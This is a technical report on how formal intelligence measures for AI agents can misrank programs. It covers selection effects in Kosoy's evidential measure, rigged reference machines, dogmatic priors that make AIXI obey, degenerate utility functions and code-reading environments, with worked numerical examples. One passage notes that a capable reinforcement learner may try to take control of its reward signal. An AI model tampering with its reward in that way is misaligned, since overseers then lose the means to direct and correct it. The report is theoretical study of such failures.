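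Premise 6 is the one open to dispute. $I_{EDT}(Q)$ is correct as a forecast, since anyone who believes the prior and finds $Q$ in a robot should expect unicorns and expect the universe to go well. The mistake is to treat the forecast as a grade for $Q$. A defender of evidential decision theory will disagree and say that a programmer who can choose $Q$ should choose it. Kosoy answers that the extra probability of unicorns is "unjustified", because a programmer building an AI knows that she determined what the program is. The programmer does know this, but $I_{EDT}$ doesn't account for it, because its prior describes the hardware and omits her.

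### The selection term

Simple algebra separates what the program does from which worlds it exists in. Kosoy describes the flaw in words, but the derivation and numbers below are this report's own illustrations.

Write $w_H$ for the prior weight of hypothesis $H$, with the weights adding up to 1. Let $p_H$ be the probability under $H$ that the memory contains $Q$ at time $t$, and let $u_H$ be the expected utility under $H$ given that it does. The conditional score is

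$$I_{EDT}(Q) = \frac{\sum_H w_H\, p_H\, u_H}{\sum_H w_H\, p_H} = \frac{\mathbf{E}[pu]}{\mathbf{E}[p]},$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over hypotheses with their prior weights. A score that kept those weights fixed, as Legg and Hutter's does, would be

$$F(Q) = \sum_H w_H\, u_H = \mathbf{E}[u].$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$I_{EDT}(Q) - F(Q) = \frac{\mathbf{E}[pu] - \mathbf{E}[p]\,\mathbf{E}[u]}{\mathbf{E}[p]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,u)}{\mathbf{E}[p]}.$$

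The numerator is the covariance of $p$ and $u$, which is positive if the universes likely to contain $Q$ tend to be good and negative if they tend to be bad. The whole fraction is the selection term, the part of the conditional score that comes from reweighting universes.

The selection term is zero if $p$ is the same under every hypothesis, as in the Legg-Hutter measure, or if $u$ is the same under every hypothesis. Only the relative probabilities of $Q$ matter. If $Q$ becomes a thousand times less likely under every hypothesis, the numerator and the denominator both shrink by a factor of a thousand, and the term doesn't change. A program that almost never exists can therefore still have a large selection term. The term is bounded, because $I_{EDT}(Q)$ is an average of the $u_H$, so even a trivial program can't score higher than the best universe that contains it.

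The derivation uses the same $u_H$ in both scores, which assumes that, within any one hypothesis, finding $Q$ in the memory and inserting $Q$ into it lead to the same expected utility. This assumption can fail when a hypothesis includes chance events. Suppose there is only one hypothesis, under which a random event early in history determines whether there will be unicorns. Then $p$ and $u$ can't vary between hypotheses, so their covariance is zero. Yet finding $Q$ is still evidence that unicorns evolved, whereas inserting it is not. The remedy is to divide the hypothesis into finer cases, one with unicorns and one without, and apply the identity to those. In general, the cases must be fine enough that, within each one, any remaining uncertainty about how the memory was filled has no bearing on utility.

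### Two universes, two programs

Suppose there are only two possible universes, a unicorn universe with a prior probability of 0.01 and an ordinary one with a prior probability of 0.99. In the unicorn universe, unicorns put a trivial program in half of all robots, but in the ordinary universe that program is in one robot in 10,000. A capable program, for comparison, is in one robot in 1,000 in both universes.

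| | Unicorn universe | Ordinary universe |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Trivial program: $p$ | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Trivial program: $u$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Capable program: $p$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Capable program: $u$ | 0.95 | 0.4 |

For the trivial program,

$$I_{EDT} = \frac{0.01 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.9 + 0.99 \cdot 0.0001 \cdot 0.1}{0.01 \cdot 0.5 + 0.99 \cdot 0.0001} = \frac{0.0045099}{0.005099} \approx 0.884$$

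$$F = 0.01 \cdot 0.9 + 0.99 \cdot 0.1 = 0.108$$

For the capable program, $p$ is the same in both universes and cancels, so both scores come to

$$0.01 \cdot 0.95 + 0.99 \cdot 0.4 = 0.4055.$$

The conditional measure therefore gives the trivial program a higher score than the capable one, 0.884 to 0.4055. With fixed weights, the capable program leads by 0.4055 to 0.108. The trivial program's selection term is about 0.776, nearly nine-tenths of its conditional score. Conditioning on the trivial program's existence raises the probability of the unicorn universe from 1% to about 98%.

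The capable program does better in both universes but scores lower overall because $I_{EDT}$ averages the two programs' performance over different mixtures of universes. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Similarly, one treatment can have a higher recovery rate than another for both mild and severe cases, yet a lower rate overall, if doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

The trivial program can get even the fixed-weights score of 0.108 without achieving anything. If an empty memory would also have led to utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then 0.108 is the expected utility when the robot does nothing. The program adds nothing to that, yet its conditional score is still 0.884.

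The trivial program is 5,000 times as likely to exist in the unicorn universe as in the ordinary one in this example, but a ratio of about 61 would be enough to match the capable program's score. At that ratio, the probability of the unicorn universe rises from 1% to about 38% given that the trivial program exists, which brings the program's conditional score to the required 0.4055.

The selection term can also hurt a good program, and this takes no unicorns at all. Suppose that half the prior weight is on a universe where asteroids often hit inhabited planets and half on a quiet one. A planetary defence program raises utility from 0.2 to 0.5 in the dangerous universe and makes no difference in the quiet one, where utility is 0.9 anyway. People mostly write such programs where they need them, so the program's probability is 0.09 in the dangerous universe and 0.01 in the quiet one. Its existence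 raises the probability of the dangerous universe to 90%, and its conditional score is

$$0.9 \cdot 0.5 + 0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.54.$$

A program that does nothing and is equally likely in both universes gets $0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9 = 0.55$. The defence program never does worse and sometimes does much better, but it scores lower because its existence is evidence of an asteroid threat. With fixed weights it would get 0.70.

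### How large the effect can be under a simplicity prior

A prior of 1% for unicorns is too high, because unicorns that like software would take many extra bits to specify under the universal prior. Kosoy says only that the score "might be high". The rough estimate below is original analysis.

A hypothesis that is $k$ bits longer than its rival starts with $2^{-k}$ times the rival's weight. After conditioning on $Q$, it leads only if

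$$\frac{p_{\text{long}}}{p_{\text{short}}} > 2^k.$$

Suppose the unicorn universe takes 20 more bits to describe than the ordinary one, so that its prior odds are about one in a million. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of 5,000 from the example gives the unicorn universe a probability of less than half a percent, and the trivial program's score drops from 0.884 to about 0.104.

Since $p_{\text{long}}$ can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed $1/p_{\text{short}}$. If a program is common in the ordinary universe, its existence can therefore do fairly little to favor exotic explanations. For example, if one ordinary robot in 16 has a blank memory, a hypothesis that predicts blank memories can outweigh the ordinary one only if it is less than 4 bits longer.

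A strange hypothesis can more easily outweigh the ordinary universe when the ordinary universe makes the program very unlikely. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 bits, the ordinary universe fills it by tossing fair coins, and the program is a string of 1,000 zeros. Its probability is then $2^{-1000}$. A hypothesis in which unicorns fill robots with zeros might take 300 extra bits to describe, and it easily outweighs the coin-tossing universe. But the hypothesis that memories start out as zeros and that there are no unicorns explains the program just as well. If leaving out the unicorns saves 280 bits, this hypothesis has $2^{280}$ times the weight of the unicorn hypothesis.

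So it isn't enough for a unicorn hypothesis to beat the ordinary universe at predicting $Q$. It also has to compete with every duller explanation of $Q$. Setting aside the correction for the hardware model, the weight of a hypothesis after conditioning is proportional to

$$2^{-\left(L(H)\, +\, \log_2 (1/p_H)\right)},$$

where $L(H)$ is its length in bits. The conditional score is then roughly the utility of the universes for which the sum in the exponent is smallest, which are the universes that explain $Q$ most economically. A long story that exists only to tie $Q$ to high utility will usually lose. Kosoy's unicorns are vivid, but they are probably among the weaker instances of the fault she had in mind.

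The asteroid example is harder to dismiss, because a dangerous universe and a quiet one may take about the same number of bits to describe. Blank memories could benefit in the same way, since robots may be more likely to sit unprogrammed in places where nobody urgently needs them, and things may be going well there. These correlations come from ordinary facts about why people write programs and need no extra mechanism, so the simplicity prior does little to suppress them.

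There is also the matter of sign. For every hypothesis in which the creatures that spread $Q$ bring high utility, there may be one about equally simple in which they bring low utility. One might hope that the two cancel. In the numerical example they don't. Divide the 1% evenly between a universe of benevolent unicorns, with utility 0.9, and a universe of malevolent ones, with utility 0, and let both kinds put the trivial program in half of all robots. Its conditional score is now

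$$\frac{0.005 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.9 + 0.005 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.99 \cdot 0.0001 \cdot 0.1}{0.01 \cdot 0.5 + 0.99 \cdot 0.0001} \approx 0.443.$$

This score is half what it was, but it still beats the capable program's, which is about 0.401 if that program can't achieve anything among malevolent unicorns either. The good and bad universes average 0.45 for the trivial program, while the ordinary universe they displace was worth only 0.1 to it. The good and bad outcomes would cancel fully only if the bad ones were as far below the ordinary level as the good ones are above it, and an ordinary level near the bottom of the scale doesn't leave room for that.

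The trivial program's score is also sensitive to the relative lengths of the two universes. If the malevolent universe is 2 bits shorter than the benevolent one, with the total still at 1%, the score falls to 0.178. If it is 2 bits longer, the score rises to 0.708. The capable program's score stays within 0.005 of 0.40 in both cases. Changing the reference machine can easily produce a 2-bit shift, and Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no known theorem limits the effect of that choice on AIXI. A detailed hardware model may reduce the dependence, as Kosoy expects.

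Using the measure to pick a program makes the problem worse, because the search covers every program that fits in memory, and a 1,000-bit memory can hold any one of $2^{1000}$ programs. Even if good and bad associations balance for a typical program, they won't balance for every program, and a search for the highest score will tend to find programs whose associations are favourable overall. Kosoy's intervention measure, metatickle measure and updateless measure, and the later policy-percentile measure, are attempts to find a score that one could safely maximise.

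### Agents that condition on their own existence

An agent that reasons about the world from inside it faces a similar problem to an outsider scoring a program, since it too can ask which worlds would contain an agent like itself. This kind of reasoning is called naturalized induction in the LessWrong reference entry *Naturalized induction*. The task is to design a method of learning from data that treats the reasoner, its inputs and its hypotheses as physical parts of the world it is reasoning about. The entry lists "conditioning on the reasoner's existence" as one of the subproblems, for instance when there may be several copies of the reasoner.

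In 2016 a forum post proposed a solution to the whole task. Kosoy replied that December that the proposed agent followed evidential decision theory and so would do poorly in situations like the smoking lesion. She was also troubled that, as the post's author had noticed, the agent doesn't seem to maximise any natural score, whereas AIXI maximises the Legg-Hutter measure. One likely obstacle is that if each agent weights universes by how well they predict its own existence, two agents will use different weights, and it is unclear which weights should be used to compare them. Kosoy pointed the author to her own evidential and causal scores from 2013, which she said require an extra parameter, and suggested that logical uncertainty might lead to something more elegant.

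*Naturalized Induction – A Challenge for Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a small example of the reweighting for a single action. An agent considers five models of the world, perhaps cellular automata, and gives each a prior probability of one fifth. It then makes an observation. Two of the models contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that makes this observation, so the agent rules out these three and gives the remaining two a probability of one half each. In one of them the only agent that makes the observation takes action $a_1$, and in the other the only such agent takes $a_2$. Conditional on taking $a_1$, the agent is therefore certain to be in the first of these worlds. If that world has the higher utility, an evidential agent takes $a_1$ "to ensure" that this world is the actual one.

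The calculation gives the same result whether or not $a_1$ does any good. If the two worlds differ only in whether a terrible war took place a century before the agent was built, the agent will still take $a_1$ to make sure there was no war. In the notation of the selection term, $p$ is 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and the calculation attributes all of the difference in utility to the action.

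A defender of evidential reasoning can reasonably reply that if both worlds contain the same deterministic agent with the same observation, it must take the same action in both. At least one of the two models must then describe a different agent or a malfunction, and an agent that knew its own workings well enough would have discarded that model before deciding. This is the tickle defence with knowledge of one's own code in place of a felt craving. It helps only to the extent that the agent can foresee its own output, and an agent that could foresee it completely would have nothing left to decide. Oesterheld doesn't present the example as a fault, and he denies that problems like the smoking lesion refute evidential decision theory.

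A commenter on his post offered XOR Blackmail as a better objection. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once the letter arrives, an evidential agent pays, because paying would mean that there are no termites. But paying has no effect on termites, and a homeowner who is disposed to pay has them just as often as one who isn't.

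The puzzle translates directly into program scores. Let the chance of termites be 1%, and let one program pay on receiving the letter while another refuses. Suppose first that time $t$ comes before any letter, and that neither program is more likely to be in a house with termites. The expected loss is then

$$\text{payer: } 0.01 \cdot 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.99 \cdot 1{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

$$\text{refuser: } 0.01 \cdot 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

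and $I_{EDT}$ correctly prefers the refuser. Now move $t$ to just after the letter arrives, so that the letter is part of the data that make up the program. A payer with a letter in its memory exists only in houses without termites and loses $1,000. A refuser with a letter in its memory exists only in houses with termites and loses $1,000,000. The measure now prefers the payer by a wide margin, though neither program has changed its behaviour.

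Oesterheld answered that an evidential agent who could commit herself before the letter came would commit to not paying. He thinks the case may count against ordinary evidential decision theory, but not against an updateless version. He added that even an agent who follows the ordinary theory might refuse to pay if she thinks she could be the predictor's simulation.

His own worry is about an earlier step, where the agent decides which worlds contain it. In a problem he calls One Button Per World, each of two possible worlds contains an agent in a room with a button. The agents are similar and have the same preferences. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in the first world and destroys 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is an instance of you. If the agent in the second world is too, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing has an expected utility of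 $0.5 \cdot 1 - 0.5 \cdot 50 = -24.5$, so you shouldn't press under either evidential or causal decision theory. If the other agent isn't you, your existence rules out the second world, and pressing has an expected utility of 1.

The decision depends entirely on whether a similar agent is similar enough. Oesterheld suspects that this question has no correct answer, because he doubts that claims about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm can be objectively true or false. Kosoy's measure avoids the question by setting a rule for reading the program off the memory, but its scores are just as sensitive to the rule. If the unicorns' version of the trivial program differed by one bit and the rule didn't count it as $Q$, then $p$ in the unicorn universe would be zero and the conditional score would fall from 0.884 to 0.1. Oesterheld leaves aside whether a world with more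 agents making the same observation is more probable for that reason. If it is, unicorns could increase the effect by filling more robots. Kosoy's rule applies to only one designated place, so extra copies elsewhere don't count.

To avoid the problem, Oesterheld considers an agent that doesn't update on its own existence. He adds to every model of the world a fictional entity, which he calls a logical zombie, that has no causal connection to anything else. The agent reasons as if it were certain to be this zombie. It therefore exists in every world, so its existence isn't evidence for any world over another. The agent still treats its actions as evidence, because what the zombie does is correlated with what happens in the world, so this removes only the part of the selection that comes from existing. A commenter objected that updateless decision theory already worked this way.

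Oesterheld was unsure about the idea. An agent of this kind never presses the button in One Button Per World, even if the second world obviously contains nothing like it, so it gives up a sure gain to avoid a loss in a world it could have ruled out.

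## Other reasons a trivial agent can score highly

A do-nothing agent can also rank near the top for reasons other than the selection term. In the original Legg-Hutter measure, every agent faces the same weights, so the selection term is zero, but a trivial agent can still win if the reference machine happens to favour it. It can also win because the utility function rewards doing nothing, or because the environment inspects the agent's code and rewards what it finds there. These faults produce results much like those of the unicorn problem, but they need different fixes.

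### The choice of reference machine

An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the machine that runs the program. Legg and Hutter note in *Universal Intelligence* that changing the machine multiplies each weight by a factor within fixed limits, but these limits can be very wide. If it takes 100 bits to translate programs for one machine into programs for the other, some weights may change by a factor of $2^{100}$ while others hardly change.

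In 2009, Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved how much damage this can do. Take any environment $\mu$ and any small number $\varepsilon$. There is a reference machine on which every agent's score is within $\varepsilon$ of half its value in $\mu$:

$$\tfrac12 V_\mu^\pi \le \Upsilon(\pi) < \tfrac12 V_\mu^\pi + \varepsilon$$

The new machine can be built from an ordinary machine and an integer $n$ with $2^{-n} < \varepsilon$. It computes the environment $\mu$ when its program is the single bit 1. When a program begins with $n+1$ zeros, the machine strips them off and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It never halts on any other program. So $\mu$ has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, while the programs for all other environments are at least $n+1$ bits longer than before, and the total weight of those environments is below $\varepsilon$.

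Suppose $\mu$ is the environment from the earlier toy example that rewards outputting 0, where "always 0" earned 1 and the learner earned 0.9. With $n = 10$, all other environments have a combined weight of less than 0.001. "Always 0" then scores at least 0.5, and the learner scores less than 0.451, however well it does in the other environments.

A milder form of the problem occurs even when the machine isn't rigged. Hibbard points out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but $\varepsilon$ of the score. An agent that makes a few lucky early moves in simple environments can therefore gain a lead that a better agent never makes up in difficult ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

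Weighting environments equally would be worse. Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, because an environment's past doesn't help to predict its future.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

Hibbard's machine favours one environment. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a machine can also favour any computable policy, including "do nothing". Call the policy $\pi$, and let $\xi$ be the ordinary universal mixture, the average of all environments under some universal prior. They define a further environment, $\nu$, which behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first departure from $\pi$, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. The new mixture is

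$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, since every environment in $\xi$ keeps some weight. Leike and Hutter call its prior the dogmatic prior.

One might expect a learning agent to discover that the threat is empty. It can't, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything an obedient agent observes, so their relative weights never change. Only disobedience would tell them apart, and it looks like a terrible bet. A departure from $\pi$ earns nothing if $\nu$ is the true environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

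$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

or about 0.048 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Obeying $\pi$ is worth whatever it would have been worth under $\xi$. If that is 0.3, AIXI obeys, and it keeps obeying until the prospects of $\pi$ fall to about $\varepsilon$.

A dogmatic prior can therefore make AIXI score close to the minimum on some Legg-Hutter measure. The prior is chosen for a computable policy that itself scores close to the minimum, and AIXI follows that policy until the remaining rewards carry too little weight to change its score much. This requires AIXI and the measure to use different reference machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI is sure to have the maximum score only when the two share one.

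Leike and Hutter can also make AIXI score badly by changing the measure instead of AIXI. They put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that does nothing scores close to 1, provided that AIXI's first action is to do something.

If the measure uses a dogmatic prior for "do nothing", then doing nothing scores within any chosen margin of the highest possible score. That highest score may be low, since a policy that earns little under $\xi$ also earns little under $\xi'$. Leike and Hutter's proof therefore shows that the trivial agent ranks at or near the top, but not that its score is high in absolute terms.

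If rewards stop counting after a fixed number of steps, there is a machine on which all policies get the same score. It scrambles the agent's actions with every possible string of bits, so the actions have no effect on the rewards that count.

Although $\pi$ is used to construct $\nu$, the weights under the dogmatic prior don't depend on which agent is being tested. This distinguishes a bad reference machine from the fault in $I_{EDT}$, where replacing one agent with another generally changes the weight of some universe. Under the dogmatic prior, the order of two agents can change only if someone changes the prior.

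### Repairs for the reference machine

The same problem does much less harm to prediction. A Solomonoff predictor makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence, and changing the machine changes that limit by only a constant. Leike and Hutter attribute the difference to exploration. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent never sees what an untried action would have led to. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues still list the problem as a limitation of AIXI.

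The obvious remedy is to require a "natural" machine, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's number of states and symbols. Hibbard would use an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people mostly describe the physical world with numbers. Legg and Veness accept that bad machines exist, but they got sensible results from a simple machine called BF, and small modifications to it made little difference. This is mildly encouraging because BF was the first machine they tried, but it is only one example.

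Leike and Hutter consider a stricter rule, under which the chosen machine and some standard machine must each be able to imitate the other with a short program. The dogmatic prior passes this test rather easily. Its machine needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to imitate the standard one (10 bits if $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000). For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program must include a description of the favoured policy, but the description of "do nothing" is very short. The rule also requires someone to choose the standard machine.

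Kosoy relies mainly on her detailed hardware model to make the choice of machine matter less. In a comment under *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, she adds that the machine should be as simple as possible, preferably lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computable functions. Otherwise, a rigged machine could assign a short program to a universe that obeys the model.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) offers a different repair, which allows rewards between −1 and 1. Each environment then has a mirror image in which every reward becomes an equal punishment, and a suitably symmetric machine gives the two equal weight. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other and its score is 0. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) extends the idea to every agent whose actions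 would stay the same if rewards and punishments were swapped. It proves that a weighted measure gives all such agents 0 if and only if turning an agent into a punishment-seeker always reverses the sign of its score.

Symmetry stops "always 0" from scoring highly, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking of the other agents, because a symmetric machine could still give most of the weight to one environment and its mirror image. Symmetry also wouldn't fix $I_{EDT}$. Scores in an environment and its mirror image cancel only if the two have equal weight, and conditioning on a program's existence makes the weights unequal if the program is likelier to exist in one than in the other.

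*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) drops the weighted sum. In one version of its test, the agent has to predict the outputs of opponents that are finite-state machines, and it passes an opponent if it eventually stops making mistakes. Its score is the largest $m$ for which it passes every opponent with at most $m$ states. "Always 0" always mispredicts the one-state opponent that always outputs 1, so it scores 0. The score has no weights that could be chosen to favor a particular agent. However, the test covers only prediction, and an agent that fails against a single one-state opponent scores 0 even if it passes all the others.

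### Degenerate utility functions

Suppose a robot's utility function is 1 if its arm never moves and 0 otherwise. A trivial program that sends no signal to the motor gets the top score, as long as nobody bumps into the robot. A capable program that understands the goal can only tie with it, and one that moves the arm to learn about its surroundings does worse.

Kosoy raised this "degeneracy problem" in 2013. For some utility functions, very simple agents are optimal even though they don't model the outside world or do anything else that people associate with intelligence. The score correctly measures how well they achieve the goal, but the goal is a poor test of intelligence.

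In the Legg-Hutter measure, the environment supplies the rewards, so an average over environments is also an average over goals. Some environments reward the agent for keeping still and others for moving. Kosoy says that the problem is "superficially absent" from this measure and appears when one replaces total reward with a chosen utility function.

Comparing the programs one universe at a time reveals this fault. In the unicorn example, the capable program did better in both universes. In the motionless arm example, by contrast, the trivial program is at least as good as any other in every universe where nothing disturbs the robot. Changing the prior or the decision theory would still leave it at or near the top.

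Kosoy conceded in 2013 that her proposal didn't solve the problem. Her answer a year later, in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, was to connect the machine to a storage device whose contents the hardware model doesn't specify. The utility function is whatever formula the storage holds at time 0. A program can read the formula and act on it, and its score averages over the formulas it might find there.

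If the weights are the same for every program, the score has the form

$$G(Q) = \sum_f w_f\, F_f(Q),$$

where $w_f$ is the total weight of the universes whose storage holds formula $f$, and $F_f(Q)$ is the expected utility of $Q$ in those universes, as measured by $f$. Suppose there are only three formulas. Keeping the arm still has weight 0.5, stacking blocks has weight 0.3, and sorting letters has weight 0.2. The trivial program earns 1 for the first goal and nothing for the others. A program that reads the storage earns 0.98, 0.9 and 0.6.

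$$G(\text{trivial}) = 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$$

$$G(\text{reader}) = 0.5 \cdot 0.98 + 0.3 \cdot 0.9 + 0.2 \cdot 0.6 = 0.88$$

If the other two goals kept their relative weights, the trivial program would win only if keeping still had more than 97.5% of the total weight. A sufficiently strange reference machine could give it that much, so the repair has the same problem as before.

Kosoy presents the variant as an alternative to reinforcement learning, where a capable agent may try to take control of its reward signal. In the variant, a program gains nothing by overwriting the storage, because the utility function is the formula stored there at the start.

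She proposed it for her updateless measure, and under $I_{EDT}$ it could easily fail. Someone who wants the arm to keep still has little reason to install a program. Suppose a trivial program is 200 times as likely to be in the memory when the storage holds the keep-still formula as when it holds either of the others. Its existence then raises the probability of that formula from 50% to about 99.5%, and its score rises from 0.5 to about 0.995. The reader still scores 0.88 if it is equally likely to be in the memory whichever formula the storage holds.

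### Environments that respond to an agent's code

An agent whose code is part of its environment can receive rewards that depend on its code, regardless of its actions. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. However capable an agent is, a trivial agent outscores it in the environment that targets it. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

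Leike and Hutter use a similar construction with ordinary environments. To favor one policy over another, they build an environment that leads both policies to the first point where their actions differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever for taking the favored policy's action. The other policy would also get the reward if it took that action, whereas the agent targeted by Orseau and Ring's environment cannot get any reward, whatever it does.

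Such environments may largely cancel out in a weighted sum. For each environment that rewards every agent except $Q$, there is another that rewards only $Q$. If the two have equal weights, every agent is rewarded in exactly one of them, so the pair doesn't affect the ranking. If the weights differ, the imbalance can matter more for trivial programs than for complicated ones, because it takes fewer bits to single out a short program.

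*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of dependence into a test. In its "extended environments", the next observation and reward may depend on both the history and the agent $\pi$ itself, which the environment can simulate in situations that never arise. The paper's measure keeps the Legg-Hutter formula but sums over extended environments whose total rewards lie between −1 and 1.

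They require that an environment respond identically to all programs that implement the same agent, so it can depend on what the agent would do but not on how its code is written. This rules out Orseau and Ring's environment if it checks for a particular piece of code. A version that checks for a particular policy is also ruled out, because no program can decide in general whether two others would give the same answers to every possible history. Less exact versions that check the agent's answers to a few histories are still allowed.

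One of their proofs uses such a check, in an environment that tests what the agent would do after a history in which it had just taken action $b$. The environment gives a reward of 1 at the start if the agent would take $a$, and no reward otherwise. One agent always takes $a$. Another does the same, except that it would take $b$ after that history. Neither ever takes $b$ in reality, so the history never occurs and they behave identically, yet the first agent receives 1 and the second receives 0. The Legg-Hutter measure gives two such agents the same score.

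In several of these environments, trivial agents do very well. One rewards the agent for acting as it would have acted if all its past rewards had been 0, which "always 0" does automatically because its actions don't depend on its rewards. In another, Tempting Button, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the remaining turns, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed a button and gains 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that pushes every button therefore averages −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and their averages ranged from −0.50 to −0.24, all lower than that of the agent that never pushes.

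Alexander and colleagues regard this sensitivity as the point of the measure, because an agent needs to reflect on its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments. That seems right on average, but a trivial agent can win individual games without reflecting. They also describe a modification that makes an agent repeat its first action in any history it could never have reached. This doesn't change the agent's actual behaviour, but it seemed to improve the performance of some standard algorithms in their experiments.

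Excluding every environment that responds to code would be a mistake. Newcomb's problem is one such environment, and Alexander and colleagues note that taking one box is clearly optimal in their framework. A measure for programs inside the universe should cover predictors and people who read source code before deciding what to run. It is difficult to keep those cases while giving little weight to environments that reward a program only for its identity.

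We can tell this fault from the one in $I_{EDT}$ by considering what would happen if we put the program $Q$ into the robot by hand. If unicorns already existed and merely tended to install $Q$, inserting it would not make unicorns more likely, and the high score would disappear. If the unicorns instead inspect robots after time $t$ and give out utility wherever they find $Q$, the insertion would cause the reward, and the score would stay high.

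| Fault | What goes wrong | Do the weights differ between agents? | What kind of repair applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence in good universes | The score credits a program for universes that merely tend to contain it | Yes | Change how the score conditions on the program |
| Bad reference machine | The prior gives too much weight to environments that favour one agent | No | Restrict the machine, make it symmetric, or replace the weighted sum |
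| Degenerate utility function | Doing nothing is the best way to achieve the goal | No | Average over many goals, for example by reading the utility function from storage |
| Environments that respond to code | The reward depends on the agent's identity or hypothetical behaviour | No | Restrict how environments may depend on the agent, while keeping cases such as Newcomb's problem |

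## Scoring a program as if it had been inserted from outside

If conditioning on a program's existence is what inflates its score, the obvious repair is to stop conditioning on it. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy defines an intervention measure, $I_{CDT}$, by imagining a "divine intervention" that turns the agent's part of the universe into $Q$ at time $t$, whatever happened before. The calculation has four steps:

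1. Draw a hypothesis $H$ from the quasi-Solomonoff distribution, without conditioning on $Q$.
2. Run the universe under $H$ up to time $t$.
3. Overwrite the agent's part of the state with $Q$ and leave everything else alone.
4. Let $H$ carry on from the altered state, and record the utility of the whole history.

The score is the average over all such draws:

$$I_{CDT}(Q) := \sum_H QS(H)\; \mathbf{E}_H\left[\, U \mid \mathrm{do}(Q) \,\right]$$

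### Why the selection term disappears

Let $x$ be everything that happens before the program is in place, and $y$ everything afterwards. The joint probability of a hypothesis and a history is then a product of four factors:

$$P(H, x, Q, y) = P(H)\; P(x \mid H)\; P(Q \mid H, x)\; P(y \mid H, x, Q)$$

Conditioning on $Q$ keeps all four factors and rescales the result. Intervening, as Everitt and colleagues define it, deletes the factor for the variable set by hand, here $P(Q \mid H, x)$. Only that factor could give a universe more weight for being likely to contain $Q$. In the earlier example with two universes, the trivial program's score drops from 0.884 to 0.108, while the capable program's score stays at 0.4055.

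The intervention also works when the unicorns' existence depends on chance within a single hypothesis. If unicorns evolve in 1% of histories, they exist in 1% of the draws whichever program is inserted, because step 2 fixes the past before step 3 changes the robot. The trivial program again scores 0.108.

XOR Blackmail comes out right too. With $t$ just after the letter's arrival, the conditional measure favoured the program that pays. Under insertion, 1% of houses have termites whichever program one puts in, so the payer loses $11,000 on average and the refuser $10,000. (Some of the inserted programs now remember a letter that nobody sent.)

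Programs with no chance of existing also get a score, because intervening doesn't require dividing by the probability of $Q$. $I_{EDT}$ is undefined for these programs.

### News value and efficacy

$I_{EDT}(Q)$ measures the news value of $Q$, or how well one should expect the universe to go after learning that $Q$ exists. $I_{CDT}(Q)$ measures its efficacy, or how much good inserting $Q$ would do. A traveller who finds $Q$ in a robot and wonders what sort of universe she has landed in wants the news value. A programmer deciding whether to install $Q$ wants the efficacy, at least if she thinks her decision can't change the past. The philosopher David Lewis complained that decision theory without causation recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", and programs likewise score well on $I_{EDT}$ for being good news.

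$I_{CDT}$ still includes the utility of 0.108 that the universe would have with an empty memory. Subtracting this baseline from every score does not change the ranking, and gives the trivial program a score of 0 and the capable one 0.2975.

### A predictor that acted before the program arrived

Kosoy recognized that $I_{CDT}$ is open to the standard objection to causal decision theory. Suppose that before time $t$, an agent called Ω prepared two boxes. Ω put 0.9 units of utility in box B1 if it expected the robot to contain a program that takes only B1 (a one-boxing program), and otherwise left B1 empty. Box B2 always holds 0.1 units. After $t$, the program finds the boxes and takes either B1 or both.

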